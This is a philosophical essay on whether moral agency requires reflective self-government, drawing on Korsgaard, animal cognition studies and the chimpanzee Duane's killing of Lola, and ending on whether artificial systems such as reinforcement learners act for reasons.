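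### Noticing a fear and questioning it

In the 2006 passage that Andrews quotes, Korsgaard says that animals lack awareness of the grounds of their actions *as* grounds. A horse, for example, might bolt when it sees a plastic bag flapping in a hedge. The ground of its action is its fear, or its perception of the bag as frightening. The horse can run without knowing that it is afraid, because its fear makes the bag look dangerous.

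The rider is frightened too, and feels an urge to jump off. But she notices the fear and the urge, so she can ask whether fear is a good enough reason to jump. Korsgaard says the rider has "reflective distance" from her impulse. If she judges whether her grounds are good and acts on that judgement, she has normative self-government.

Kant would answer the rider's question with his test of what every rational being could will, but one can accept the rest of the view without that test. Korsgaard draws the same distinction for beliefs. An intelligent animal learns to take one thing as a sign of another, but a rational one can ask whether it is good evidence. She treats whether any species besides humans can do this as an empirical question, and says that as far as we know none does.

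### From self-government to a theory of mind

Andrews reads this as a demand for a theory of mind and builds an argument from it, which she then rejects:

1. A moral agent must be autonomous.
2. An autonomous agent must be able to act for reasons.
3. To act for reasons, an agent must recognise that it has them.
4. Reasons for action are sets of beliefs and desires that move the agent to act.
5. So a moral agent must be able to recognise beliefs and desires, which takes a theory of mind.
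6. If apes have no theory of mind, they are not moral agents.

Korsgaard's two kinds of autonomy make the first premise ambiguous. Apes and cats are both autonomous in the primitive sense, so the argument needs the stronger sense, normative self-government. Andrews objects that this assumes a Kantian view of morality. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, might be satisfied with an agent that compares two outcomes and picks the better one without considering its reasons.

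The second premise is easy to accept, since an agent that never acted for reasons would have little to govern. The third is much more doubtful, and Korsgaard doesn't seem to hold it herself. She says that, by analogy with people, we can call an animal's fear its reason for running, "although he does not know that about himself". Butterfill's *two kinds of purposive action* distinguishes actions that occur because they are reasonable from those that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. A horse that runs from a wolf acts reasonably in the first way, whether or not it can also do so in the second.

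A Kantian could repair the argument by dropping the claim about acting for reasons. Autonomy in the strong sense is the ability to examine one's grounds, so an autonomous agent must be aware of them. But then the first premise becomes the claim that a moral agent must be able to examine its grounds, which Andrews disputes.

The fourth premise treats reasons as states of mind. The woman who missed her train to help a stranger was presumably thinking about the fall, not about her belief that the stranger had fallen. If the fall was her reason, she could recognise it as one by seeing that it warranted help, without thinking about beliefs. A state of mind is occasionally the reason, as when someone sees a therapist because she is terrified of dogs. Korsgaard could reply that anyone who asks whether the fall is a good enough reason to miss a train must notice that she is inclined to treat it as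 one. This is plausible, but noticing an inclination requires much less than a full theory of mind.

The conclusion about theory of mind is too strong, because Korsgaard's passage is about an agent's awareness of its *own* fears, desires and inclinations. A child or an ape could be wrong about where Maxi will look for his chocolate and still know that it was afraid. A chimpanzee might also be very good at working out what its rivals want and believe, yet never ask whether its own wants justify its actions.

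### Young children

Andrews also objects that Korsgaard's requirement excludes young children, who don't understand some of the implications of beliefs until mid-childhood. She thinks people start to treat children as moral agents once the children can move around and depend less on a carer. In her view, children enter morality when they first try to shape their own behaviour, whatever process produces the attempt.

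Common sense is less clear about whether toddlers are moral agents than Andrews suggests. Parents tell off a two-year-old who bites, but they may be teaching her to become responsible rather than blaming her as someone who already is. Korsgaard holds that infants are rational beings whose reason has not yet developed. This claim is meant to secure their moral standing, and it doesn't make them responsible for anything. So a Kantian can agree with Semler that toddlers are not yet moral agents.

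Six-year-olds, whom people do blame for lying or bullying, seem to have at least the beginnings of the ability to examine their reasons that Korsgaard requires. A child of that age can often say that she was angry and shouldn't have hit her brother. The objection would be more serious if the requirement excluded such children.

### Adults who can't explain their judgements

Research on adults is a more serious challenge. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told students about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. When an interviewer pointed out that some of their reasons, such as the risk of birth defects, did not apply, many dropped those reasons but still said it was wrong. Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people mostly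 use reasoning to defend them afterwards.

In 2007 Marc Hauser and colleagues published a large online study of judgements about runaway trains. About 85% of people thought it permissible to turn a train onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead of five. Only about 12% thought it permissible to push a man in front of a train to save five. Most of those who judged both cases could not give a reason that explained the difference. According to The New York Review of Books, Hauser thinks that moral judgement results largely from unconscious processes, and that a moral agent need not be able to state its reasons.

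In both studies, people judged stories rather than deciding what to do themselves. Being unable to state a principle is also different from being unaware of a motive. A woman who refuses to push the man may know that she refuses out of horror at killing someone with her own hands. She can ask whether that horror should stop her even if she doesn't know which principle separates the two cases.

Confabulation, which means sincerely giving a false explanation of one's own behaviour, is more of a problem for Korsgaard. Andrews says Hauser's participants confabulated when they justified their answers. If people are often wrong about their motives, they will often examine the wrong ones.

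The usual reply is that a moral agent must be able to examine its reasons but need not always do so. *Morality and Rationality* defends this view and adds that deliberation can be very brief, intuitive or habitual. It cites Thomas Aquinas, who thought people can be responsible even when they neglect to use their reason.

Harriet Smith, in Jane Austen's novel *Emma*, is an example of this kind of neglect. She turns down a proposal of marriage because her friend Emma thinks she should. According to *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard’s approach to ethics*, Korsgaard says that Harriet does not act autonomously, because she lets Emma guide her instead of following principles of her own. But Harriet could have thought for herself, so it is reasonable to criticise her for not doing so, while it would make no sense to criticise the horse for this.

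Andrews accepts that Haidt's findings are compatible with this reply, but says that people would then be failing to meet their moral obligations most of the time. That follows only if they are obliged to examine their reasons every time they act. Moral agents may need the ability to examine their reasons without having to use it each time, just as a driver must be able to brake but doesn't have to brake constantly.

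Korsgaard goes further than the reply. *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures* (Godfrey-Smith, 2021) quotes her as saying that people are conscious of their motives in a way that means they cannot act without endorsing them. If endorsing a motive means asking whether it is a good one, Haidt's findings make her claim doubtful. If going along with a motive counts as endorsing it, the claim is safer, but endorsement then looks a lot like the cat's sense that a mouse is something to chase. The reply's weaker claim, which is only about ability, is easier to defend.

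### Whether reflection gives an agent control

People seldom examine their motives, but the ability to do so may matter because it gives them control over those motives. Mark Rowlands, who thinks that animals can act for moral reasons without being responsible for what they do, rejects this argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he finds it in the followers of both Kant and Aristotle. On this view, an agent that cannot scrutinise its motives cannot control them, so it makes no sense to say that it *should* resist or embrace them, and they therefore cannot be moral reasons.

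Rowlands disputes that scrutinising a motive gives an agent control over it. A man who is angry with a colleague might draft a cruel email to her, notice his anger, judge that it does not justify the email, and delete the draft. Although his judgement seems to have controlled his anger, one can ask what control he had over the judgement, which may have come from his upbringing or a good night's sleep. A further thought about whether to trust the judgement would raise the same question. Frankfurt's theory of higher-order desires ran into a similar regress.

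A Kantian might answer that a person can control an action without controlling everything that led to it. The man's judgement makes his behaviour depend on whether he thinks the email is justified, which would otherwise have made no difference. An animal can also hold back, for example when fear outweighs hunger, but on Korsgaard's view it can't do so on the grounds that its impulse is unjustified.

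Korsgaard's work suggests another answer, which distinguishes explaining an action from deciding what to do. A psychologist can explain the man's judgement by his upbringing. But while the man is deciding, he can't treat his judgement as one more event to predict, because he still has to make up his mind. On this answer, the regress is a problem only for someone who looks at the decision from outside.

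The appeal to the decider's point of view helps little with animals, since we can observe an ape's decisions only from outside. The appeal to what behaviour depends on is better, but it concedes part of Rowlands's point. Reflection adds to the control an agent already has, and it helps only if the agent can act on its conclusions. In Mele's example, Alice judges that she should get rid of her desire for heroin but is unable to do so.

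Schrynemakers argues in *Animal Morality* that animals have enough control for morality without reflection, because they can unconsciously select from different motivations. On this view, they still lack the self-reflection and understanding that full responsibility requires. The chimpanzees that held back from taking a friend's pineapple may have selected between motives in this way.

### What justifies morality and what moral minds are like

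According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon Fitzpatrick and Erik Nelson object that the demand for reflection confuses two questions: what gives moral obligations their authority, and what it takes to have a moral psychology. Kantians answer the first by appealing to self-conscious reflection, but this doesn't settle the second. A child can know that 7 + 5 = 12 without knowing the axioms from which mathematicians prove it. Similarly, people can think that murder is bad without being able to justify that belief as philosophers do.

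Nelson, in *Kantian Animal Moral Psychology*, also accuses Korsgaard of using "rationality" in two senses. As Nelson reconstructs her argument, rationality is necessary and sufficient for morality, and animals are not rational, so they are not moral. In the first premise, rationality involves the freedom that people must attribute to themselves when they decide what to do, but in the second it is a psychological ability that scientists can look for. Kant thought that no psychological finding could establish or rule out this kind of freedom, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Nelson concludes only that Kantians should treat the question of whether animals act morally as open.

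Korsgaard could reply that she needs only the psychological sense. Whatever freedom turns out to be, a creature with no idea that it ought to do something can't do it *because* it ought to. This reply would support the conclusion that such a creature lacks one kind of moral motive, but it would not show that this is the only kind.

In *Animal Morality*, Fitzpatrick argues that the core of the debate is largely about how to use the word "morality", and recommends asking which specific psychological mechanisms animals have. This is good advice for describing an animal's mind, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the animal is responsible, because whether blame is fitting is a question about justification. It seems unfair to blame a creature for ignoring a demand it could never have understood. Fitzpatrick and Nelson's objection is therefore stronger against the claim that unreflective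 animals have no moral motives than against the claim that they aren't moral agents.

### Acting for reasons without reflecting on them

Korsgaard thinks that unreflective animals have reasons only by analogy with people. Fred Dretske, Susan Hurley and Hans-Johann Glock each argue that some of them act for reasons in a fuller sense, but they set different minimum requirements for doing so.

Dretske holds that an animal acts for a reason only if what its internal state represents helps explain its behaviour. He thinks individual learning can make this so. In his example, a bird eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and vomits. Later it avoids a viceroy, which looks like a monarch but is harmless in the example. The bird avoids the viceroy because of what it takes the viceroy to be, and its own experience explains why this keeps it away. Dretske counts that as acting for a reason, though a mistaken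 one. Korsgaard would call it intelligence. An entirely unlearned routine would fail Dretske's test because it comes from natural selection rather than the animal's own learning.

The requirement that an agent learn its behaviour from experience is probably too easy to meet. In Adams's experiment, rats that had earned 500 rewards had learned to press a lever in this way, and they kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. It would be odd to say that they still had a reason to press or were acting for one.

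In *Making Sense of Animals*, Hurley requires more flexibility. An agent must be able to use different means to the same end and the same means to different ends, and it must be able to make mistakes about them. It doesn't need concepts that it can apply to any subject. Hurley suggests that philosophers who think otherwise have treated reasons as fundamentally reasons for *belief*, when reasons for action may come first.

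One of Hurley's examples is Sheba, a chimpanzee whom the psychologist Sally Boysen studied. Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets, and Boysen gave that dish to another chimpanzee and the remaining one to Sheba. Sheba kept pointing to the larger amount, so she got the smaller one. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba already understood, Sheba pointed to the smaller number and got more sweets. On Hurley's account, Sheba acted for a reason in the numeral task even though she couldn't apply the same reasoning to real sweets.

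Korsgaard could cite the same experiment. Sheba seemed unable to step back from her desire for the bigger pile when the sweets were in front of her. The numerals presumably weakened the desire without giving her a way to question it.

Glock's requirement follows from his view that reasons are facts, not states of mind. An animal acts for a reason if it has a goal, notices a fact that bears on the goal, and acts in light of that fact. If a chimpanzee finds its stick too short to reach some termites and fetches a longer one, its reason is that the first stick is too short. It doesn't have to think about its own beliefs or desires. For Korsgaard, the chimpanzee has chosen a means to an end that it cannot question. If Glock is right about what reasons are, the fourth premise of the theory-of-mind argument is false.

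### Looking for reasons in behaviour

Some people treat a consideration as a reason without having examined it. Andrews (2020), in *Naïve Normativity*, retells a story from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who asked a Mapuche man why he was mixing wood ash into corn. The man answered that it was the custom. The ash releases niacin, which prevents pellagra, a fatal disease. The man didn't know this justification, but he could see that adding ash was the right way to make the dish.

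Andrews thinks apes might have norms of this kind. Members of a group would follow a pattern of behaviour by choice, expect others to follow it, and expect them to punish anyone who doesn't. She says punishing violations is the only available nonverbal evidence that an individual thinks others *ought* to follow a rule. But an animal might punish another simply because it dislikes what the other did. The evidence would be stronger if the animal punished deliberate violations but not accidental ones, or corrected its own violation when nobody was there to punish it.

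Even this would show only that an animal applies a standard to behaviour, whereas Korsgaard asks whether it can apply one to its own motives. The chimpanzees that gave up a box after a researcher took out a stone were responding to a fact that undermined their evidence, and a similar experiment could test whether an ape responds to a fact that undermines a motive. Suppose a drink from a blue bottle makes an ape anxious for an hour, even when nothing around it is dangerous. An ape that had learned this might ignore its fear of a harmless box after drinking from the blue bottle, but not after drinking water. It would then behave as if it could ask whether its fear was a reliable sign of danger.

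A simpler explanation is that the ape has learned boxes are safe after the blue bottle. It might also use the anxiety itself as a cue, as rats may do in drug-discrimination experiments. The rats learn to press one lever after a drug that causes anxiety and another after salt water. They respond to some effect of the drug, perhaps the anxiety, but nothing suggests that they consider what it justifies.

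The experimenter could make these explanations less likely by testing the ape in a new situation. If the ape had learned about the bottle only with boxes, the experimenter could test whether it also discounted its fear of a strange noise the first time it heard one. If it did, that would show it had learned something fairly general. But it could still be following a rule such as "after the blue bottle, ignore alarm", without considering whether alarm is ever a good reason to run.

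Language gives researchers more evidence, because a person can say that she was afraid and decided that her fear was no reason to run. But people confabulate, so her report doesn't prove that she reasoned this way. No single test separates responding to a reason from responding to it *as* a reason, even in adults. The evidence that people can do the latter comes from many kinds of behaviour together. People ask one another for reasons, argue about whether an excuse is good enough, and sometimes give up something they badly want because they can't defend wanting it. Nobody has yet shown that apes question their own desires in a comparable way.

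## Whether responsibility requires autonomy

Andrews and Korsgaard disagree about what autonomy involves, but both assume that a moral agent must have it. If they are wrong, an ape that never questions its desires might still be responsible for what it does. A killing in a wild chimpanzee community is a good test case because philosophers who question this assumption can judge the killing differently.

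### The death of Lola

Duane was a former alpha male who had taken to leading females away from the group to isolate and dominate them for sex. When he tried this with a female called Lola, she misunderstood and presented herself for mating on the spot. He repeatedly tried to make her follow him, but she didn't. He eventually beat her and threw her out of a tree, and she died of her injuries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the story from the writer Carl Safina, who interprets the attack as rage caused by frustration, since it otherwise makes no sense for a male to kill a fertile female.

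Duane had a strategy and was not simply following a fixed action pattern. Chimpanzees can restrain their impulses and foresee many of the results of their actions. On Beauchamp and Wobber's account, leading females away was probably autonomous, but the attack may not have been if he could not control his rage. Yet people would probably blame a man who killed someone in a similar rage, and his loss of control would be a weak defence.

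Four views of responsibility give different answers about Duane:

| View | What responsibility requires | Duane's motive | Is Duane to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Understanding moral demands and governing oneself by them | Not a moral matter | No |
| Rowlands | Moral understanding | Morally bad | No |
| Quality of will | Acting from good will, ill will or indifference | Ill will or indifference | Yes, if he is capable of concern for others |
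| Reasons-responsiveness | Acting from a process that responds to reasons and is one's own | Insensitive to Lola's suffering | Yes, if the process could have responded to it |

### The traditional view

On the traditional view, a moral agent must be able to ask whether it ought to act as it does. *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?* (Simoneau-Gilbert, 2025) traces the modern version of this view in animal ethics to Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). Regan held that animals and young children can harm others but "cannot do what is right, nor can they do what is wrong". If Regan was right, Lola's death was bad and Duane caused it, but he did not wrong her.

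The man who kills in a rage is a problem for this view, because he doesn't stop to reflect either. Musschenga (2015), in *Moral Animals and Moral Responsibility*, discusses a similar problem about habits. People often act well or badly out of habit, without thinking, and others still hold them responsible. Musschenga's explanation is that both people and animals can intervene in their habits, but only people can do so deliberately. The violent man could have realised after an earlier outburst that he was dangerous, and resolved to walk away next time. Nothing suggests that Duane could have made such a resolution.

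This is a good defence of the traditional verdict on Duane, but the verdict doesn't show that responsibility requires autonomy. Duane presumably also doesn't know that killing is wrong, and that ignorance alone might excuse him. Many people who excuse Duane would also excuse a chimpanzee that had learned to control its temper but could not understand that hurting others matters.

A better test case for the autonomy requirement is someone who understands morality but can't govern himself. Addicts are a common example, and people generally hold them responsible to some extent.

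### Rowlands's moral subjects

In *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, Rowlands (2012) defines a moral subject as a being that is motivated by moral considerations at least some of the time. Rowlands thinks some animals are moral subjects but none are moral agents, because they don't understand their actions well enough to be responsible for them.

One example is a dog in Chile that weaved through the traffic on a busy highway to drag an injured dog to safety. According to Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, Rowlands counts an emotion as moral if it meets three conditions:

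1. It is about something, as the rescuer's distress was presumably about the injured dog.
2. There is a moral claim that corresponds to it, such as "this creature's distress is bad".
3. If the emotion is not misguided, that claim is true.

The dog only needs an emotion that reliably responds to what makes the situation bad and moves it to act. It doesn't need to be able to think the claim.

Whether Duane meets these conditions depends partly on whether he was angry *with* Lola or only frustrated. If he was angry with her, his anger might correspond to the claim that she ought to have gone with him. That claim is false, so his anger would be misguided, but it could still be a moral emotion. If he was only frustrated, as a person might be with a jammed door, his feeling is hard to match to a moral claim. Simoneau-Gilbert argues that anger in animals expresses expectations about how others ought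 to treat them, which favours the first reading, but an observer would find it hard to tell the two apart.

Rowlands uses a human case to show that a motive can be bad even if the agent is not responsible. In 1993 two ten-year-old English boys, Robert Thompson and Jon Venables, abducted, tortured and murdered the toddler James Bulger. They had planned to kill a child that day. Rowlands thinks that the boys were too young to be morally responsible, but that it would be absurd to deny that their motives were evil.

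Delon doesn't think the case shows this. A court convicted the boys, presumably partly because of their motives, so it did not treat bad motives and responsibility as separate matters. Judging children's motives also helps them become responsible, which gives adults a reason to do it that does not apply to Duane.

In *The Moral Agency of Animals*, Ring thinks that Rowlands confuses moral agency with moral autonomy. Ring regards autonomy as an ideal that some humans can aim for, and thinks responsibility does not require it. Delon raises a related dilemma. If the Chilean dog acted out of moral concern, it is unclear why it doesn't deserve credit. If it deserves none, then "acting for moral reasons" means less than Rowlands suggests. This dilemma is serious only if moral concern is enough for responsibility.

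### Quality of will

In 1962 the philosopher Peter Strawson described gratitude and resentment as responses to the good or ill will that people show one another. On theories that develop this idea, someone is responsible for an action if it expresses good will, ill will or indifference.

In a well-known discussion, Nomy Arpaly considers Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck has absorbed the morality of a slave-owning society, so he believes that he ought to turn Jim in and sees his failure to do so as weakness. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise anyway. He helps Jim because Jim is a person and a friend, which is also why helping him is right, although Huck doesn't see it that way.

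Huck's case counts against some versions of the autonomy requirement. He doesn't endorse the motive he acts on, so on Frankfurt's model it isn't fully his own, and yet he seems to deserve praise for acting on it. Christman could reply that Huck's upbringing distorts his reflection. But Huck can reflect, and he agonises over what to do. His case suggests that an agent can deserve praise without endorsing his motive, but it doesn't show that a creature with no capacity for reflection can.

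Arpaly denies that responsibility requires autonomy, but she still excludes animals. She says that a dog can't grasp or track things like friendship or respect for persons, so calling it vicious would be like calling it a philistine for not appreciating Mahler. Borchert and Dewey, in *In Praise of Animals*, reply that pain matters morally too, and that dogs can certainly respond to pain. This seems right, so Arpaly's argument at most limits what dogs can be responsible for.

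Delon applies the theory to Grace, an elephant who tried to help the dying matriarch of another family and became distressed when her efforts failed. If Grace acted out of concern for the matriarch, she showed good will even if she had no concept of right and wrong. By the same reasoning, Duane showed ill will towards Lola, or at least indifference.

But a falling branch has no concern for Lola either, so a lack of concern can count against Duane only if he was capable of concern. Chimpanzees sometimes hug the loser of a fight, and many researchers take this as a sign of sympathy. This is some evidence that a chimpanzee like Duane could have cared about Lola's suffering.

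Behdadi, a philosopher at the University of Gothenburg, defines moral agents by their participation in shared practices of moral responsibility, such as objecting to bad behaviour and making amends for it, rather than by their individual abilities. Behdadi's main example is play among dogs and their relatives. A dog bows to invite another to play, and dogs that play too roughly can lose playmates.

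Under this approach, it matters whether other chimpanzees object to attacks like Duane's and whether he takes any notice. Researchers could study this without settling whether chimpanzees reflect. Oddly, the approach also implies that Duane might be less responsible in a community that let males do as they liked.

### Responsiveness to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998) hold that a person is responsible for an action if the psychological process behind it responds to reasons and is her own. Whether the process responds to reasons depends partly on what it would have led her to do if her reasons had been different. A shoplifter who would have put a bottle back if she had noticed a guard responds to at least some reasons. Someone who would have stolen it in full view of the police may not.

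These requirements resemble the competency and authenticity conditions for autonomy, so the theory may weaken the autonomy requirement without dropping it. Much depends on what makes a process the agent's own. If an agent has to reflect on a process and approve of it for it to be her own, Duane almost certainly isn't responsible. Borchert and Dewey think this demands too much. Infants draw conclusions about new cases from past ones, and it would be absurd to say this reasoning isn't theirs until they have reflected on it and approved of it.

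Borchert and Dewey propose that an agent is praiseworthy if she does the right thing and the reasons that make it right also explain why she did it. Their main example is Scarlett, a cat that rescued her five kittens from a burning building and went on tending them afterwards, although burns on her eyelids kept her from opening her eyes. The danger to the kittens made the rescue right and also explains why she went in. Borchert and Dewey argue that any condition demanding enough to exclude Scarlett would probably exclude Huckleberry Finn as well.

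Simply reversing the rule doesn't explain blame. A pickpocket who steals for the thrill is to blame, although the thrill is not what makes stealing wrong. He is to blame because he fails to respond to the reasons against stealing. Duane failed to respond to Lola's suffering, so the question is whether the process behind his attack could have responded to it.

If Duane would have stopped when a stronger male approached, the process responded to danger, but that doesn't show it could have responded to Lola's pain. It would be more relevant if attacking males sometimes stopped when their victims screamed, even with no other chimpanzee near enough to intervene.

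Borchert and Dewey also point out that wild animals often lack a decent alternative. A wolf that stopped killing deer might starve, so it is hard to say that killing them is wrong. This excuse does not apply to Duane, who could apparently have left Lola alone without losing much.

### Being blameworthy and being someone's to punish

If Duane is to blame, it may seem that somebody should punish him. Courts in medieval Europe did try farm animals, dogs, rodents and insects, and punished some of them in public. Rowlands assumes that hardly anyone would want to go back to this, and takes our reluctance as a reason to deny that animals are responsible.

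Borchert and Dewey reply that an agent can be blameworthy without anyone having the right to punish them. You may rightly judge that a friend's partner treats her badly without having any right to intervene. You can also think badly of a murderer in a history book, whom nobody can punish any more. Whether someone is blameworthy depends on what they did and why, but blaming or punishing them is a further action that needs its own justification. That justification is missing in Duane's case because humans have no way to make him understand what a punishment is for.

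Marc Bekoff and Jessica Pierce go further and say that animals are moral agents only within their own communities. On this view, other chimpanzees could hold Duane responsible, but humans could not. This is hard to reconcile with how people praise animals. When a three-year-old boy fell into the gorilla enclosure at Brookfield Zoo in Illinois, the gorilla Binti Jua cradled him and kept the other gorillas away, and the American Legion gave her a medal. If humans can praise a gorilla, Bekoff and Pierce need to explain why humans can't blame a chimpanzee.

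One possible explanation is that blame requires more than praise does. Some philosophers think an agent deserves blame only if it could have acted otherwise, while praise requires only that it acted for the right reasons. Binti Jua could then deserve praise even if she could not have ignored the boy, but Duane would deserve blame only if he could have held back.

The objection is hardest for retributivists to answer, who think it good in itself that wrongdoers suffer in proportion to what they did. In *Punishing Moral Animals*, Shupe (2021) argues from retributivist assumptions that if some animals are moral agents, some of them sometimes deserve punishment, and explores the idea that humans are best placed to punish them. Someone who finds this conclusion absurd could reject retributivism instead of denying that animals are moral agents.

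Punishing an animal seems less absurd when it lives with people. Martha Nussbaum would hold a trained dog somewhat accountable for biting a child, because the dog can reliably follow rules. Simoneau-Gilbert also thinks people may be justified in holding some domesticated animals responsible.

Delon warns that calling animals wrongdoers could harm them. Jared Piazza and colleagues found that people gave an animal less moral standing if they saw it as harmful, however intelligent or sentient it was. Farmers who already regard wolves as a nuisance might treat them worse if they also thought them immoral. This is a good reason to be careful about how we talk about animals, but it doesn't affect whether Duane was to blame.

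### Children and degrees of responsibility

Children become responsible gradually. Strawson said that parents have to strike a shifting balance between managing young children and treating them as people who answer for what they do.

A being can be responsible for some actions but not others. According to David DeGrazia, it is responsible only for actions where it can understand a rule, roughly what the rule is for, and what happens if someone breaks it. A six-year-old may be responsible for hitting her brother but not for repeating a family secret, because she doesn't yet see why secrets matter. Responsibility for a single action can also vary in degree. Two children may both know that hitting is wrong, but one may find it much harder to control herself.

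Duane might therefore be responsible to a small degree. Delon doubts that people could adjust their reactions to match, since they often blame children more than they should.

Nailer suggests asking which abilities justify which responses. This helps with Duane, because people can respond to him in several ways:

- Thinking badly of him for how he treated Lola may require only that he was capable of caring about her.
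- Demanding that he answer for the attack makes sense only if he can understand the demand.
- Expecting him to work on his temper makes sense only if he can see it as something to change.

The last of these requires something close to the self-government that Korsgaard and Christman describe, so responsibility in that sense requires autonomy. Thinking badly of Duane doesn't seem to require autonomy. A defender of the traditional view could object that this isn't *moral* blame, since people also think badly of a vicious dog. Gary Watson, for example, thinks judging someone's moral character presupposes that they can adopt ends of their own. Delon replies that chimpanzees, orcas and dolphins seem to hurt one another intentionally, and concludes that we can judge some animals' characters without holding them accountable.

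### Duties and legal personhood

Some judges have held that only those who can bear duties can have legal rights. In 2014 a New York appeals court refused to recognise a chimpanzee called Tommy as a legal person, partly because chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. A group of philosophers including Andrews replied in a 2018 brief that infants can't bear duties either, but are still persons with rights. New York's highest court rejected a similar claim on behalf of an elephant called Happy in 2022, and Colorado's Supreme Court rejected one on behalf of five zoo elephants in 2025.

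## Whether artificial systems act for reasons

Duane wanted something from Lola, whether or not he was responsible for killing her. It is less obvious that a computer program wants anything, even if it runs without human help. If the program has no motives and does not act for reasons, it would not be responsible under any of the four views, even though they differ about Duane.

### Two meanings of "autonomous"

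Engineers call a machine autonomous if it works without supervision. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, contrast a self-driving car, which can find its own way, with a remote-controlled car, which someone must steer constantly. The self-driving car has machine autonomy, but it does not govern itself in the sense Christman's conditions describe, because the passenger chooses the destination and the car has no view about whether to go there. A person can also govern herself while working under supervision. A junior doctor whose supervisor checks every prescription may still live by her own values.

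Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed three criteria for agency in 2004, which Formosa and colleagues summarise as follows:

- Interactivity: the system perceives its environment and responds to it.
- Autonomy: it acts without constant direction from outside.
- Adaptability: it changes its behaviour through experience.

In this list, "autonomy" has the engineer's sense of running unattended. One objection is that the three criteria are too easy to meet. A spam filter reads and sorts incoming email, runs unattended, and changes how it sorts when its user moves a message out of the junk folder. It meets all three criteria, but it would be strange to say that it has a reason for rejecting an advertisement. The criteria may be enough to identify agents in a very weak sense, but they can't show that a system acts for reasons.

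Formosa and colleagues think that current AI systems lack even basic agency. They say that a bacterium steers towards nutrients to survive, whereas a program pursues an objective that its designers set. But the bacterium didn't choose survival as its aim either, which weakens the contrast. They also argue that language models, which learn to produce text from huge amounts of writing, can't adapt to new situations because their training data are fixed. But a model can use information it receives during a task. If a user mentions that a file has moved, the model can look for it in the new place.

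### Learning from rewards

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks that whether a system is an agent depends on how it learned. In supervised learning, a program sees many examples with the right answer attached, such as photographs with the label "cat", and learns to produce that answer. In reinforcement learning, it tries things out and receives rewards, as a rat does with a lever. Butlin says that both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs, which is enough for agency on Dretske's criteria. But he thinks only systems trained by reinforcement learning are sensitive to instrumental value, the value an output has because of what it leads to later. For example, a chess program can learn to give up a knight because this makes it easier to win twenty moves later. Butlin concludes that, of the two, only systems trained by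 reinforcement learning are agents.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of a text, where the right answer is always available, and then often use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks such as programming. If Butlin is right, the second stage could turn a text predictor into an agent.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) counts an agent in this sense as acting for reasons only if it uses a model of its environment to search ahead. A chess program of this kind represents the fact that a move leads to checkmate. Given the program's aim, that fact counts in favour of the move, and the program makes the move because of it. The same kind of model-based learning explains why a rat stops pressing a lever for spoiled food.

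Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that even systems that only store values show a kind of intentionality, which they compare to quick, unreflective human thinking. They have a point, since people do many things on purpose without planning them. But such a system would keep pressing a lever for spoiled food until experience taught it otherwise, and it is hard to say what its reason for pressing would be. Butlin's line between the two kinds of system therefore seems better placed.

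### Dung's five dimensions

Leonard Dung doubts that a single line can separate agents from non-agents. His *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes agency along five dimensions, so one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others.

| Dimension | What it measures | What has at least a little of it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking some states and avoiding others | All living things, chess programs |
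| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt, and learning about the world | All animals, some game-playing programs |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | All animals, some robots |
| Planning | Taking steps that pay off later | Scrub jays, reinforcement learning systems |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Humans, perhaps intelligent animals |

Autonomy here is again mostly meant in the engineer's sense, although Dung adds that a highly autonomous system must rely more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in. Dung also rates language models as having no efficacy if they only produce text for a person to read. Many models now edit files and run other programs, so they would score higher on efficacy, but this doesn't affect whether they act for reasons.

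Dung replies to Butlin that searching ahead with a model is only an advanced form of goal-directedness. Parts of a person's brain calculate the results of possible arm movements, but she can't notice or think about these calculations, and we wouldn't call them *her* reasons. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can also reflect on its reasons, then endorse or revise them. The beliefs must be separate enough from its motives that the same belief can combine with different motives, and they must respond to new evidence. Dung leaves open whether a system could have reasons of its own in some simpler way.

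The question of whether artificial systems act for reasons is close to the dispute between Korsgaard and those who think a chimpanzee can fetch a longer stick for a reason without reflecting on it. The example of the calculations behind a person's arm movements shows that a calculation inside an agent isn't enough for acting for a reason, but it doesn't show that reflection is what is missing. The calculations may fail to be the person's reasons because they are cut off from the rest of what she believes and wants. A chimpanzee's knowledge that its stick is too short might not be cut off in this way, and the same could be true of what an artificial system represents.

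### Adapting to different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tries to define agents without examining their internal workings. On this account, agents are systems that would change their policy, meaning their way of choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A company that sets its prices to maximise profit does count as an agent, since it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

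Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{go right}) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{go left}) = 0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.30$$

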